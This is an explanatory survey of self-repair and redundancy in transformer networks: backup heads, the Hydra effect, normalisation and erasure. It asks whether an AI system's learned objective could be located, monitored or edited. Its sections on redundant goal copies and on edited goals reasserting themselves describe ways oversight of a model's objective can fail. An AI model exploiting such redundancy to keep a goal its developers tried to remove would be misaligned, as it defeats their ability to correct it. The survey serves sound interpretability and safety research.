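# Self-repair and redundancy in neural networks, and whether a single objective can be located

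## What does it mean to locate a network's objective?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training changes the parameters little by little so that the network's outputs score better on a measure the developers have chosen. Nobody writes the steps the trained network uses to turn input into output. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out those steps afterwards, mostly by studying activations, the numbers the network computes along the way. One of its basic methods is to switch off a component, meaning any part that researchers can intervene on separately, and see what changes. Self-repair, the tendency of other components to partly compensate for the missing one, complicates both this method and the AI safety project of finding, inside a trained network, the objective it pursues.

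*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the idea of a learned internal objective its standard form. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, so it is not an optimizer. A training procedure is an optimizer, and the network it produces might be one too, in which case the paper calls the network a mesa-optimizer. The base objective is the measure that drives training, and it can differ from the mesa-objective, which is the criterion the network itself applies. Suppose an agent earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward throughout training,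 so among blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent might go for either.

Watching the agent on the training mazes can't show which of those two objectives it has, and this is the main reason for wanting to look inside the network. Someone who could locate the objective could check it before the agent meets a blue door, monitor it during use, or perhaps change it. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, list monitoring, modifying and predicting AI systems among the field's goals. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, describe the aim more bluntly as telling reliably whether a network is an optimizer and "what its true goal is". The search could fail because a network may not be an optimizer, as Hubinger and colleagues accept, in which case it has no mesa-objective to find.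 It could also fail because a network can represent an objective explicitly without representing it in one place.

### Readable, influential, in sole control

Researchers who say they have found a network's goal may be making any of three claims, which differ greatly in strength. The weakest is that they can tell from certain activations what the agent is pursuing or where that thing is. A stronger claim is that changing those activations changes what the agent does. The strongest is that those activations alone determine which goal the agent pursues, so nothing elsewhere in the network would maintain the old goal after an edit.

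The usual tool for reading a network's activations is a probe, a small model that learns to predict some fact from them. Because a probe picks up correlation, it can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the network's output, as Sharkey and colleagues point out. They would use probes only to suggest hypotheses for causal tests.

An experiment with a language-model agent suggests that a goal can be readable from a network's activations even when changing them at a single layer doesn't change the network's behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, navigate a grid of text characters towards a goal square. A probe on a middle layer identified the goal square in 83 to 99% of cases, depending on grid size. It tended to mark neighbouring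 squares as well, but its best guess was on average less than two steps off even on the largest grids. The researchers then paired grids that had the agent or the goal in different positions and required different moves, and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying at a single layer changed the chosen move in 0 of 456 runs. Copying at all layers together did change it, either at the positions that spell out the grid or just before the answer. This is weak evidence about location, since replacing every layer's activity over the whole grid comes close to showing the model the other grid. The single-layer result covers only three layers and 7-by-7 grids, and Arghal and colleagues call the experiments preliminary.

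A robot-control model shows a similar gap. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, studied π0.5, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They looked for task progress, the share of a task still to be done. This is not a goal, though it is measured against one. Their definitions split readability in two:

- A quantity is weakly decodable if a probe can read it on fresh examples of the kind it learned from.
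- It is strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, follows along when experimenters alter the inputs on which the quantity depends.
- It is steerable if pushing the activations along the probe's direction makes the model act as it would had the quantity really changed.

A plain probe at the first layer predicted progress almost perfectly (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit). Its reading barely changed when the experimenters swapped "pear" for "apple" in the instruction, so it probably relied on the picture alone. A probe at a later layer, also trained on swapped instructions, did respond to the swap but was much less accurate. When Bhardwaj and colleagues pushed progress forward by a fifth at the first layer, the later layers' readings did not move, and the robot's actions came no closer to those of the later stage. They conclude that progress is not steerable, which seems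 a little strong given that they used only five demonstrations and pushed at the layer where the plain probe's reading had barely changed with the instruction.

*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering along some directions found by probes changed behaviour as predicted, but steering along the direction for the audience's expertise did not, even though a probe could read it. So a probe's ability to read a direction doesn't show whether that direction influences behaviour, and only an intervention can settle the question. *Representation Without Control* (2026) accordingly treats reading and steering together as a stricter test than either alone.

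Some definitions require that a representation influence what the network does. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes goals as representations that control rational behaviour, unlike desires, which may have no effect on behaviour, and habits, which may not be rational. Harding's criteria for a representation, as *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) paraphrases them, require that activations carry information about a property, that the model use that information for its task, and that the activations be able to misrepresent the property. A pattern of activity that the model doesn't use fails both definitions, even if a probe can decode it accurately. "Goal representation" can also be used more loosely, for any internal activity that encodes what an agent is pursuing or where it is. This use doesn't imply that the activity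 affects behaviour, so it is safer when that is in doubt.

Neither standard requires sole control. An agent might carry two copies of its goal, both readable and both influential. A researcher who found one copy would satisfy Harding's criteria but could still be wrong about what the agent would do without it. Such redundancy may occur in practice. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found activity that partly redirects an agent, along with signs that other mechanisms track the same target.

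### The parts of a transformer

Most of the evidence on self-repair comes from transformers, the design behind current language models. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe a transformer as a set of components that communicate through a running sum. The model cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector starts the residual stream at the token's position. Every layer then reads from the stream and adds its own output to it:

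zˡ = zˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ

Here zˡ is the residual stream after layer l, aˡ is the output of that layer's attention part, and mˡ is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention part consists of heads that work in parallel. Each head copies information from earlier positions in the text to the current one and adds its result to the stream independently of the others. The MLP processes each position separately, passing its vector through a set of neurons.

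After the last layer, the model normalises the stream, usually by dividing the vector by a measure of its overall size. It then multiplies the result by a matrix to give each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, as a possible next token. A last step converts the logits into probabilities.

Since the stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum, with one term per component, if the normalising factor stays fixed. A researcher can therefore say that a certain head contributed 3 to the logit for "Rome". But every later component reads the stream that the head wrote to, so what those components add may depend on the head's output.

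### Ablation, patching and freezing

The interventions differ in what they put in place of a component's output. Take a head H in a model that is completing "The Colosseum is in":

| Intervention | What replaces H's output |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | A vector of zeros |
| Mean ablation | The average of H's outputs over many prompts |
| Resample ablation | H's output on another prompt drawn at random, say one about a baseball player |
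| Activation patching | H's output on a prompt chosen for one difference, "The Louvre is in" |
| Freezing | H's own output from the undisturbed run, held in place while the researcher ablates an earlier component |

Researchers use some of these names loosely, and resample ablation is really activation patching with a random source.

The choice of replacement value strongly affects how much damage an ablation appears to do. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value, and there is no reason to think that it represents "no information" in the network. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) separate two kinds of damage. Replacing a component's output deletes what it had to contribute on this input. It may also insert misleading information, so that later components treat the input as a different one or receive a combination that never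 occurred in training. To isolate the deletion, Li and Janson searched for the constant value that does the least harm. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an older language model, using sentences in which the model has to name the person who receives something. For the median component, the loss under the best constant was 33% of the loss under mean ablation, 18% of that under resample ablation and 11% of that under zero ablation. On this task, then, most of the harm in a typical zero ablation came from inserting the zeros.

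Activation patching is the more selective tool. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a procedure in which the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replacing one component's activations with the saved ones, and compares the logits for "Paris" and "Rome". Both prompts are in English and ask for a location, so patching shows an effect for components that deal with the landmark, but not for those that handle only the language or the request for a location.

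The direction of copying also affects what the experiment tests. Copying activations from an altered prompt into a normal run tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, while copying normal activations into a run on the altered prompt tests whether they are sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. Showing that certain activity alone controls the goal requires both. Editing that activity must be enough to install the new goal, and the old goal must disappear when the activity that carried it is removed.

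### Direct and total effect

Ablating a head can change a logit directly, through the head's own term in the sum, and indirectly, through the terms of later components that use its output. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) separates these routes with definitions from the theory of causation. Let Z be the ablated component, z′ the value that replaces its output, and Y the logit. Let M be all the other components and m their values in the undisturbed run. The notation do(…) marks values that the experimenter sets, and Y alone is the undisturbed logit.

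Total effect: TE = Y(do(Z = z′)) − Y

Direct effect: DE = Y(do(Z = z′, M = m)) − Y

An ordinary ablation measures a component's total effect, since later components are free to respond. The direct effect is what remains when everything else is frozen. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes a shortcut for computing the direct effect of a head in a transformer, which is to run the model normally, then subtract the head's original output from the final residual stream and add the ablated output, so the change reaches no later component.

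Suppose head A adds 3 to the logit for "Rome", a later head B adds 1, and nothing else contributes, so the logit is 4. Zero-ablating A with B frozen leaves a logit of 0 + 1 = 1, so the direct effect is 1 − 4 = −3. If B doesn't use A's output, B still adds 1 when it is free to respond, and the total effect is also −3. Both measurements imply that A contributes 3. In such a sum, with the normalising factor fixed, the total effect minus the direct effect is exactly the change in what the later components contribute, which is zero here.

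If B does depend on A, we would expect losing A to make B worse, and McGrath and colleagues began with that expectation. Ablating an important component should hurt performance and may break other components downstream, so the total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect. They remark that a drop in performance under ablation seems like a reasonable definition of importance.

That work examined how a language model chooses one next token, and applying the same reasoning to an agent with a goal is a further step. An agent may keep heading for red things after we remove some activity from its network. This shows that the activity was not in control only if no other part of the network takes over when the part in control is removed.

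## What happens when an important part is removed?

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described the first well-documented takeover of this kind in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small, a small language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. They built their sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random, and scored the model by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated one. Over 100,000 sentences, the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The difference averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the repeated one.

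A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers propose to explain one behaviour. The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for this task finds the names, discards the one that appears twice, and outputs the one that is left. They traced it backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that confines a change to chosen routes through the network. To test a head, they replaced its output with its output from a similar sentence about three unrelated people, and let the change reach the logits while they froze all the other heads. This comes close to measuring the head's direct effect. They then looked for the heads that influence the ones they had found, and repeated this step back towards the start of the sentence.

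Three late heads stood out. On average they put 59% of their attention on the correct name, and they copy whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues called them name movers. Two other late heads do the reverse and lower the logit of the name they attend to. The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads:

| Class of head | Number | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Mark the word after the first "John" as following "John" |
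| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | Produce the same signal by another route, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Bring the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
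| Backup name movers | 8 | Contribute little until the name movers are gone |

The table contains two kinds of redundancy, parallel copies and backups. Parallel copies carry the same information at the same time. For example, the three name movers all copy the same name in the undisturbed model, and the duplicate token heads and induction heads both signal that "John" has appeared before. A backup contributes little in the undisturbed model and much more once the primary, the component that normally produces the behaviour, is removed.

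Wang and colleagues found the backup heads while checking whether they had missed a name mover, which seemed possible because most classes of heads had several members. They knocked out all three known name movers at once by mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name to output but keeps the grammar. The logit difference fell by only 5%, when it should have fallen sharply. When they repeated the path patching in the damaged model, heads that had barely mattered before had the largest direct effects.

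"Backup name mover" is a loose label for these heads. Wang and colleagues chose the eight by an admittedly arbitrary cutoff, an effect above 2%, and only four behave much like name movers. Of the others, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two attend mainly to the repeated name. After the knockout, both negative name movers also opposed the correct name less, and one began to support it. So part of the recovery came from weaker opposition rather than from other heads taking over, and the 5% figure doesn't separate the two effects.

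Judged only by the total effect of removing them, the name movers seem hardly to matter, although they are the main source of the answer in the intact model. The backups are just as easy to overlook, because removing one from an intact model does little. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds that all eight backups rank near the bottom of the model's heads by single ablation, but near the top by how much their importance grows after the name movers are removed.

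### Faithful, complete, minimal

The backups also raise the question of when an explanation of a behaviour is finished. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria. F(M) is the average logit difference of the whole model M, and F(C) is the same score with everything outside the circuit C knocked out.

A faithful circuit does the task about as well as the full model, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. For the 26 heads the gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's score. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) studied the same circuit and found that its measured faithfulness was highly sensitive to the ablation method. The 87% was measured with mean ablation over sentences with three names and might not hold under another method.

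A circuit can be faithful and still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model runs two identical circuits side by side and gets the answer right if either one works. Someone who has found only one of them has a perfectly faithful explanation. Completeness is meant to catch this. For every subset K of the circuit, it compares the circuit without K to the model without K:

|F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)| should be small.

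In the example, let K be the circuit that has been found. Removing K leaves nothing in the explanation, but the model still answers correctly using its other circuit. The gap between the two is therefore large, and the explanation fails. An agent with two copies of its goal would pose the same problem.

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues had to sample. Random subsets gave small gaps, and so did removing whole classes of heads. But a greedy search, which built K step by step to maximize the gap, found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09, against an original score of 3.56. The circuit therefore badly fails the paper's own completeness test. These subsets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what they had in common. The circuit also leaves out the MLPs. In early experiments, knocking out any single MLP layer after the first did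 little harm, but knocking out all eleven together left the model unable to do the task. The MLPs might be redundant with one another, but removing so many layers at once could also have broken the model in other ways.

Minimality asks that no head be there for nothing. For each head v there should be some set K such that, once K is gone, removing v as well makes a clear difference:

|F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)| should be large.

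The set K matters because of heads like the backups, which add almost nothing while the name movers are working. The test has to remove the name movers first, or a backup would look superfluous. All 26 heads passed, but the threshold was low, and the weakest head changed the score by only about 1% of its original value.

Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller circuit without the backups and negative name movers, and it was about as faithful as the full one. Faithfulness alone gives no reason to include the backups, even though they determine what the model does when the name movers are missing. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads easily showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete, but the two circuits did about equally badly under the greedy search.

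### The Hydra effect

These results came from one model and one kind of sentence, and Wang and colleagues said they did not know whether compensation would appear elsewhere. A year later, McGrath and colleagues found it in a larger model doing a different task. They used a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, with 32 layers, and 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time by resample ablation. Because a single random replacement gives noisy results, they averaged over replacements from 15 other prompts. They measured the logit of the token that the undisturbed model ranked first.

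"The Hydra Effect" found that, contrary to the researchers' expectation, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to raise its contribution to the logit, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The researchers named this effect after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off, though they noted that the comparison is imperfect because the model's output still suffers on average. Many of the later MLP layers normally lower the logit of the leading token, and after the ablation they lowered it less.

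To measure the whole response, McGrath and colleagues added up the changes in all the later layers. Write c(aˡ) and c(mˡ) for what the attention and MLP parts of layer l contribute to the logit, and Δc for the change in that contribution after attention layer k is ablated. The compensatory effect is

CE = Σ Δc(aˡ) over layers l > k, plus Σ Δc(mˡ) over layers l ≥ k.

The MLP sum starts at layer k because the MLP comes after attention in the same layer. In the earlier example, two heads supported "Rome", with A contributing 3 and B contributing 1. If ablating A makes B rise from 1 to 3, the compensatory effect is 2. The direct effect of the ablation is −3, so the logit falls by only 1, from 4 to 3.

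Later layers compensated most when a middle layer was ablated, restoring about 70% of the lost logit. McGrath and colleagues fitted a line predicting compensation from the ablation's direct effect, and its slope was below one at every layer past the thirteenth. These ablations therefore still did damage, but much less than they would have done with the later layers frozen.

The fit was closest at layer 23, where the line explained 92% of the variance. This means that how much layer 23 had contributed on each prompt predicted very well how much the later layers would make up, not that they repaired 92% of the loss. At that depth, almost all of the response came from MLP layers reducing their opposition. The most regular compensation in the study is therefore not a Hydra effect in the strict sense, which requires another attention layer to raise its contribution. Attention layers played the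 larger part when the ablation came earlier in the network.

Wang and colleagues had guessed that compensation came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step, which could lead the network to develop backups. But the Chinchilla model in this experiment was trained without dropout, so compensation can arise without it. McGrath and colleagues say that they disprove the dropout hypothesis. They are right if the hypothesis is that compensation requires dropout, but dropout could still have encouraged the backups in GPT-2.

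McGrath and colleagues left another question open, which matters more for the search for goals. An attention layer may both raise a token's logit directly and supply information that later layers use. When layer 20 responds to the loss of layer 18, it might replace only the missing direct effect on the logit, or the missing information too. In the examples, most other attention layers barely changed. That could happen in either case, or if those layers never used the information at all. The researchers thought that distinguishing these possibilities would require ablating several layers together.

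### Single heads on ordinary text

Both studies used narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath and colleagues removed an entire layer at a time. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, asked whether compensation also occurs on ordinary text with much smaller interventions. They ablated individual attention heads in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. For Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens from the Pile, the dataset it was trained on. They again used resample ablation and recorded how the logit of the actual next token changed.

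Their measure is

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the total effect of the ablation and ΔDE is its direct effect. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit. The ablation replaces the head's output with one from unrelated text, which contributes about nothing, so ΔDE is about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is about −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair is nearly the same quantity as the compensatory effect, but McGrath and colleagues held the final normalising factor fixed, while Rushing and Nanda count its changes as part of the repair.

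Other outcomes are possible for the same head. The values in this table, apart from the second row, are only for illustration:

| Change in logit | Self-repair | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | The later components make up nothing |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | They make up part of the loss |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | They overshoot, and the prediction improves |
| −0.8 | −0.3 | They do worse without the head, which adds to the loss |

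Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in every model family they tried, mostly in the later layers. To study each head's main function, they focused on the 2% of tokens to which it contributed most. Self-repair on these tokens was substantial for many heads, but removing a head usually still left a small, noticeable loss.

The repair was also very uneven. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for each of several heads in Pythia-410M. Two of the heads looked well repaired on average, but on individual tokens the repair ranged from almost none to more than the head had contributed, so the model sometimes predicted the right token better without the head. Another head made sizeable contributions, but they had no clear relation to the effect of removing it. Rushing and Nanda say that a simple statement such as "all late heads are repaired by 70%" is false. The 70% that McGrath and colleagues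 measured is an average over factual prompts and whole layers, so it would be a mistake to apply it to a particular head on a particular input.

Researchers have also observed that the backup name movers in the circuit for indirect objects sometimes move names on ordinary text, even when no part of the model has been removed. "Backup" evidently describes these heads' role on one task, and the same head may play a primary role on other text.

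Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is a limited problem for people trying to find circuits. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so an ablation that understates their importance by half will still tend to pick out the right ones. This seems reasonable for the average head on ordinary text, but less so for the naming task, where removing the three most important heads together lowered the score by only 5%.

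The measure tracks only what a component writes directly to the logits, which is a serious limitation for anyone interested in goals. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because those layers work through later ones. A goal representation would presumably also act indirectly, by informing the components that choose an action. Rushing and Nanda mention evidence, which they call anecdotal, that previous token heads and induction heads don't seem to be repaired. These heads mostly pass information to other heads. The evidence is too weak to rely on, but it is a reason to doubt that results about the last step of a computation extend to earlier steps.

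### Less repair in larger models

The most recent measurement uses Wang's naming task again and suggests that the amount of repair depends on a model's size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared six Pythia models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. Pythia models suit this comparison because they were all trained on the same data in the same order. In each model, the researchers zeroed the outputs of the heads that fetch the answer name, starting with the most important, and measured how far the logit difference fell.

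Removing ten heads reduces the direct contribution more in some models than in others, so Gupta and colleagues compared the models after each had lost 0.5 logits of it. The smallest model compensated for about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost. The largest compensated for about 0.12, leaving a net loss of 0.38. The overall trend also held in a second family of models, OPT.

Much of the difference comes from heads that oppose the correct name, like Wang's negative name movers. These heads are much weaker in the larger Pythia models, so their opposition can fall by less after an ablation. (*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that this opposition is coupled to the primary heads even in an undamaged model, so calling its reduction a repair is misleading.) Other heads also compensate less in the larger models. At a somewhat larger loss of about 0.8 logits, the remaining attention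 heads compensated for roughly 80% of what the opposing heads had left unrepaired in the 410-million-parameter model, and 9% in the 12-billion-parameter one.

Gupta and colleagues also damaged heads without removing them. They stored the parameters of ten heads in the 410-million-parameter model at very low precision, with deliberately poor settings. The heads' contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54, so the model compensated for about two thirds of the loss. Compensation can therefore happen when a head's output is degraded, as well as when it is replaced outright.

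If self-repair generally shrinks as models grow, ablation should measure a part's importance more accurately in large models than in GPT-2 small. But the figures above for different sizes come from zero ablation, which Li and Janson found does most of its harm by inserting a misleading value, and the zeros may hurt larger models more. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because repair also shrank with size when Gupta and colleagues lowered the precision of the heads' parameters, which leaves the heads working. The figures also cover only one task, and even 12 billion parameters is small by current standards. The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model in the Hydra study made up 70% of its losses on factual prompts, although that study removed whole layers rather than selected heads, so the comparison is hardly fair.

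### Repair now, later, or after retraining

The recovery described above happens within one forward pass, a single run of the network from its input to the scores for the next token. During that pass, the parameters don't change and the model produces no new text that could help it recover. Researchers also describe models recovering over a long answer or after further training. These recoveries have different causes and support different conclusions about what the network contained at the time of the intervention.

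A network can also sometimes recover from damage to its input within a single pass. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small attention-only transformers to continue uncorrupted number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. At test time, they replaced some of the numbers. With 40% of the positions corrupted, the ten-layer model still gave the correct continuation about half the time.

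Patching clean activations into the corrupted run showed where the damage mattered. In the first layer, patching a corrupted position changed the correct token's logit about 20 times as much as patching an intact one. By the fourth or fifth layer, patching intact positions had the larger effect, and near the last layer almost all of the effect came from patching the position where the model makes its prediction. Five pretrained language models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, showed a similar shift on questions with corrupted wording.

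This is further evidence that a network can tolerate damage it never encountered in training, but it is weaker evidence that networks have backup mechanisms. Garg and Beck treat the two as related but distinct problems. When numbers are missing from a sequence that rises by two, the remaining numbers still show the rule, so the redundancy is in the input and the network may not need a spare mechanism to use it. An agent could benefit in the same way if its goal is both written in its instructions and visible on its screen. Removing either one would test how the agent reads its surroundings, but would provide little evidence of how many copies of the goal it holds internally.

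#### Recovery over later tokens

A language model produces a long answer one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next pass, which gives the model a way to recover that a single pass doesn't offer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, while pushing their activations towards an unrelated topic. They did this by adding a fixed vector to the residual stream at one layer for every token of the answer. The vectors came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into a large set of directions, many of which correspond to recognisable topics.

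Llama-3.3-70B, steered with a vector for body positions, began its explanation of probability by discussing standing, sitting and lying. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation, even though the vector was still active. A second language model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

Such recoveries were rare. Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved in 3.8% of its steered answers, and four smaller models did so in under 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials. The count includes only answers in which the model explicitly said it was starting over, so it would have missed any other recoveries.

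Off-topic text seems to be the main trigger for a restart. McKenzie and colleagues gave the opening of a derailed answer to the same model without steering, and it restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% for the steered model. Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain. The steered model's continuations scored 8.7 for relevance with no preceding text, 30.4 after a clean on-topic passage of the same length as the model's own correction, and 54.5 after the correction itself. The clean passage therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the correction's particular wording or from something inside the network.

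The recovery in this experiment doesn't show that a backup took over from a damaged primary, because no part had been removed and the user's question was in the prompt the whole time. As the experiment shows, editing a model's activations to change what it is doing can work at first and then wear off, because the model can still read the original task. Someone who edits an agent's goal and checks only its next move could miss a return to the old goal ten moves later.

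#### Recovery after retraining

The slowest kind of recovery changes the model's parameters. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained three small language models to label the names of people, places and organisations in text. They then ranked every neuron in each model by how differently it responded to place names and to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the model on the same task.

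When important neurons were removed from DistilBERT, a model with 66 million parameters, its F1 score (a measure of labelling accuracy, at most 1) fell from 0.937 to 0.034. Two passes through the training data brought it back to 0.915. The neurons most responsive to place names had been concentrated in the last layer, but after retraining they were most common two layers earlier. The neurons that now responded to place names tended to be ones that had responded to something similar before. For example, one that had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" came to respond to "Damascus" and "Maltese" as well.

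Results from the other models are less clear. In DistilGPT2, removing the place-name neurons lowered the score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing the same number at random lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. The ranking had evidently missed the neurons on which that model's labelling depended. DistilBERT could be expected to relearn place names, because its retraining data were full of labelled examples. The speed of its recovery suggests that what remained after the removal was a good starting point.

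The equivalent for a goal would be to delete it and then keep training the agent in an environment that still rewards pursuing it. The goal might well return, perhaps in a different layer from the one the developers were monitoring. But they could not tell from its return whether the agent already had a second copy when they deleted the first. They could find that out only by testing the edited network before any retraining, and DistilBERT failed almost completely at that stage.

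## Why does the rest of the network compensate?

A network can compensate for a lost component without having a second source of the missing information. Some of the compensation is a by-product of how a transformer scales its activations. Some occurs because later components had been cancelling part of the lost component's output and now have less to cancel. Only a backup that has the missing information and can supply the answer by itself could preserve a deleted goal. Researchers who want to know whether a goal is stored in one place therefore need to know how a network compensated, as well as how much. So far, the evidence on how networks compensate comes from language models predicting a single token.

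### Normalisation

The simplest mechanism is the final normalization. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. An ablation usually changes that size, and therefore the divisor. Rushing and Nanda found that this division accounts for a good part of the self-repair, though they had expected attention heads and MLPs to do nearly all of it.

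Let r be the final residual stream, S the normalising factor, and u the weights that turn the stream into the logit of one token:

logit = u · r / S

Suppose an ablation changes a head's output by Δh. Everything later is frozen except the normalising factor, which goes from S to S′. The new logit is

logit′ = u · (r + Δh) / S′ = (S/S′) × (logit + ΔDE)

where ΔDE = u · Δh / S is the direct effect of the ablation, computed with the original factor. Subtracting the old logit gives

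Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Self-repair is Δlogit − ΔDE, so normalisation contributes (S/S′ − 1) × (logit + ΔDE) to it. Suppose the logit was 10 and the head contributed 0.5 of it. If S/S′ is 1.02, normalisation restores 0.02 × 9.5 = 0.19, more than a third of the loss. If it is 1.06, normalisation restores 0.57, and the logit ends up higher than it started. Small changes in S matter because they rescale all of the remaining logit, which is much larger than a single head's contribution.

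This works as repair only if the ablation shrinks the stream. Write r = q + h, where h is the head's output and q is everything else. The squared length of the stream is |q|² + 2q·h + |h|². Zero ablation leaves |q|², which is smaller unless q points strongly away from h. Resample ablation replaces h with an output of similar length that is mostly unrelated to q, so the stream shrinks only if q·h is positive, which means the head and the rest of the network push in similar directions. That is likely on tokens where the head pushes strongly towards the correct answer, since other components probably push towards it too.

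Rushing and Nanda checked this on a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens to which it contributed most. The normalising factor fell on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. This model runs each layer's attention and MLP in parallel, so only normalisation can respond when a head in the last layer is ablated. Zero-ablating another head in that layer still sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had contributed positively to it.

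The repair from normalisation is hard to summarise in one number, because a head's direct effect is often close to zero and dividing by it gives absurd values. Rushing and Nanda again took each head's top 2% of tokens, divided the repair from normalisation by the head's direct effect, and capped the result between 0 and 100%. The average was around 30% in many layers. They treat this as a rough indication, partly because capping hides the cases in which normalisation restores more than the head's direct effect. They describe the figure in their summary as a share of all self-repair, but they calculated a share of the head's direct effect. If the network restores 60% of a head's direct effect, and normalisation provides 30 of those 60 percentage points, then normalisation accounts for half of the self-repair, not 30%.

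How much normalisation contributes also depends on the choice of score. Gupta and colleagues measured the gap between the logits of two names, which is about 4.6 in GPT-2 XL, so a 2% shrinkage adds less than 0.1 logits. After they removed the ten most important name-fetching heads from that model, the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits, and only about 0.14 of this came from normalisation.

Normalisation amplifies everything that remains in the stream, right or wrong, so this kind of repair isn't evidence that the network holds the lost information anywhere else.

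### Erasure and copy suppression

Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's logit, and a later neuron reads the head's output and subtracts 0.7. Together they contribute 0.3. If a researcher ablates the head, the neuron's subtraction disappears too, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The head's direct effect was 1, so the measured self-repair is 0.7, although no component has supplied anything new. Rushing and Nanda call the subtraction erasure and its disappearance anti-erasure. This happens only if the neuron causally depends on the head. If some earlier component drives them both, ablating the head leaves the neuron's −0.7 in place, and there is no self-repair.

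McGrath and colleagues had seen the opposing effect of whole MLP layers weaken after an ablation. To find the neurons responsible, Rushing and Nanda ablated a head just before the final MLP layer in Pythia-160M and identified, for each token, the neuron in that layer that repaired the most. Most of these neurons had lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards, even though the layer as a whole usually raised it. In Llama-7B, the neuron that repaired the most, out of 11,008 in the final layer, made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

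Nothing suggests that these are dedicated repair neurons. In the Pythia experiment, no neuron was among the top ten for self-repair on more than 16% of tokens. Anti-erasure in a few neurons is also only part of what happens in an MLP layer. Roughly 40% of the neurons changed their contribution slightly after an ablation, and many of those changes cancelled out.

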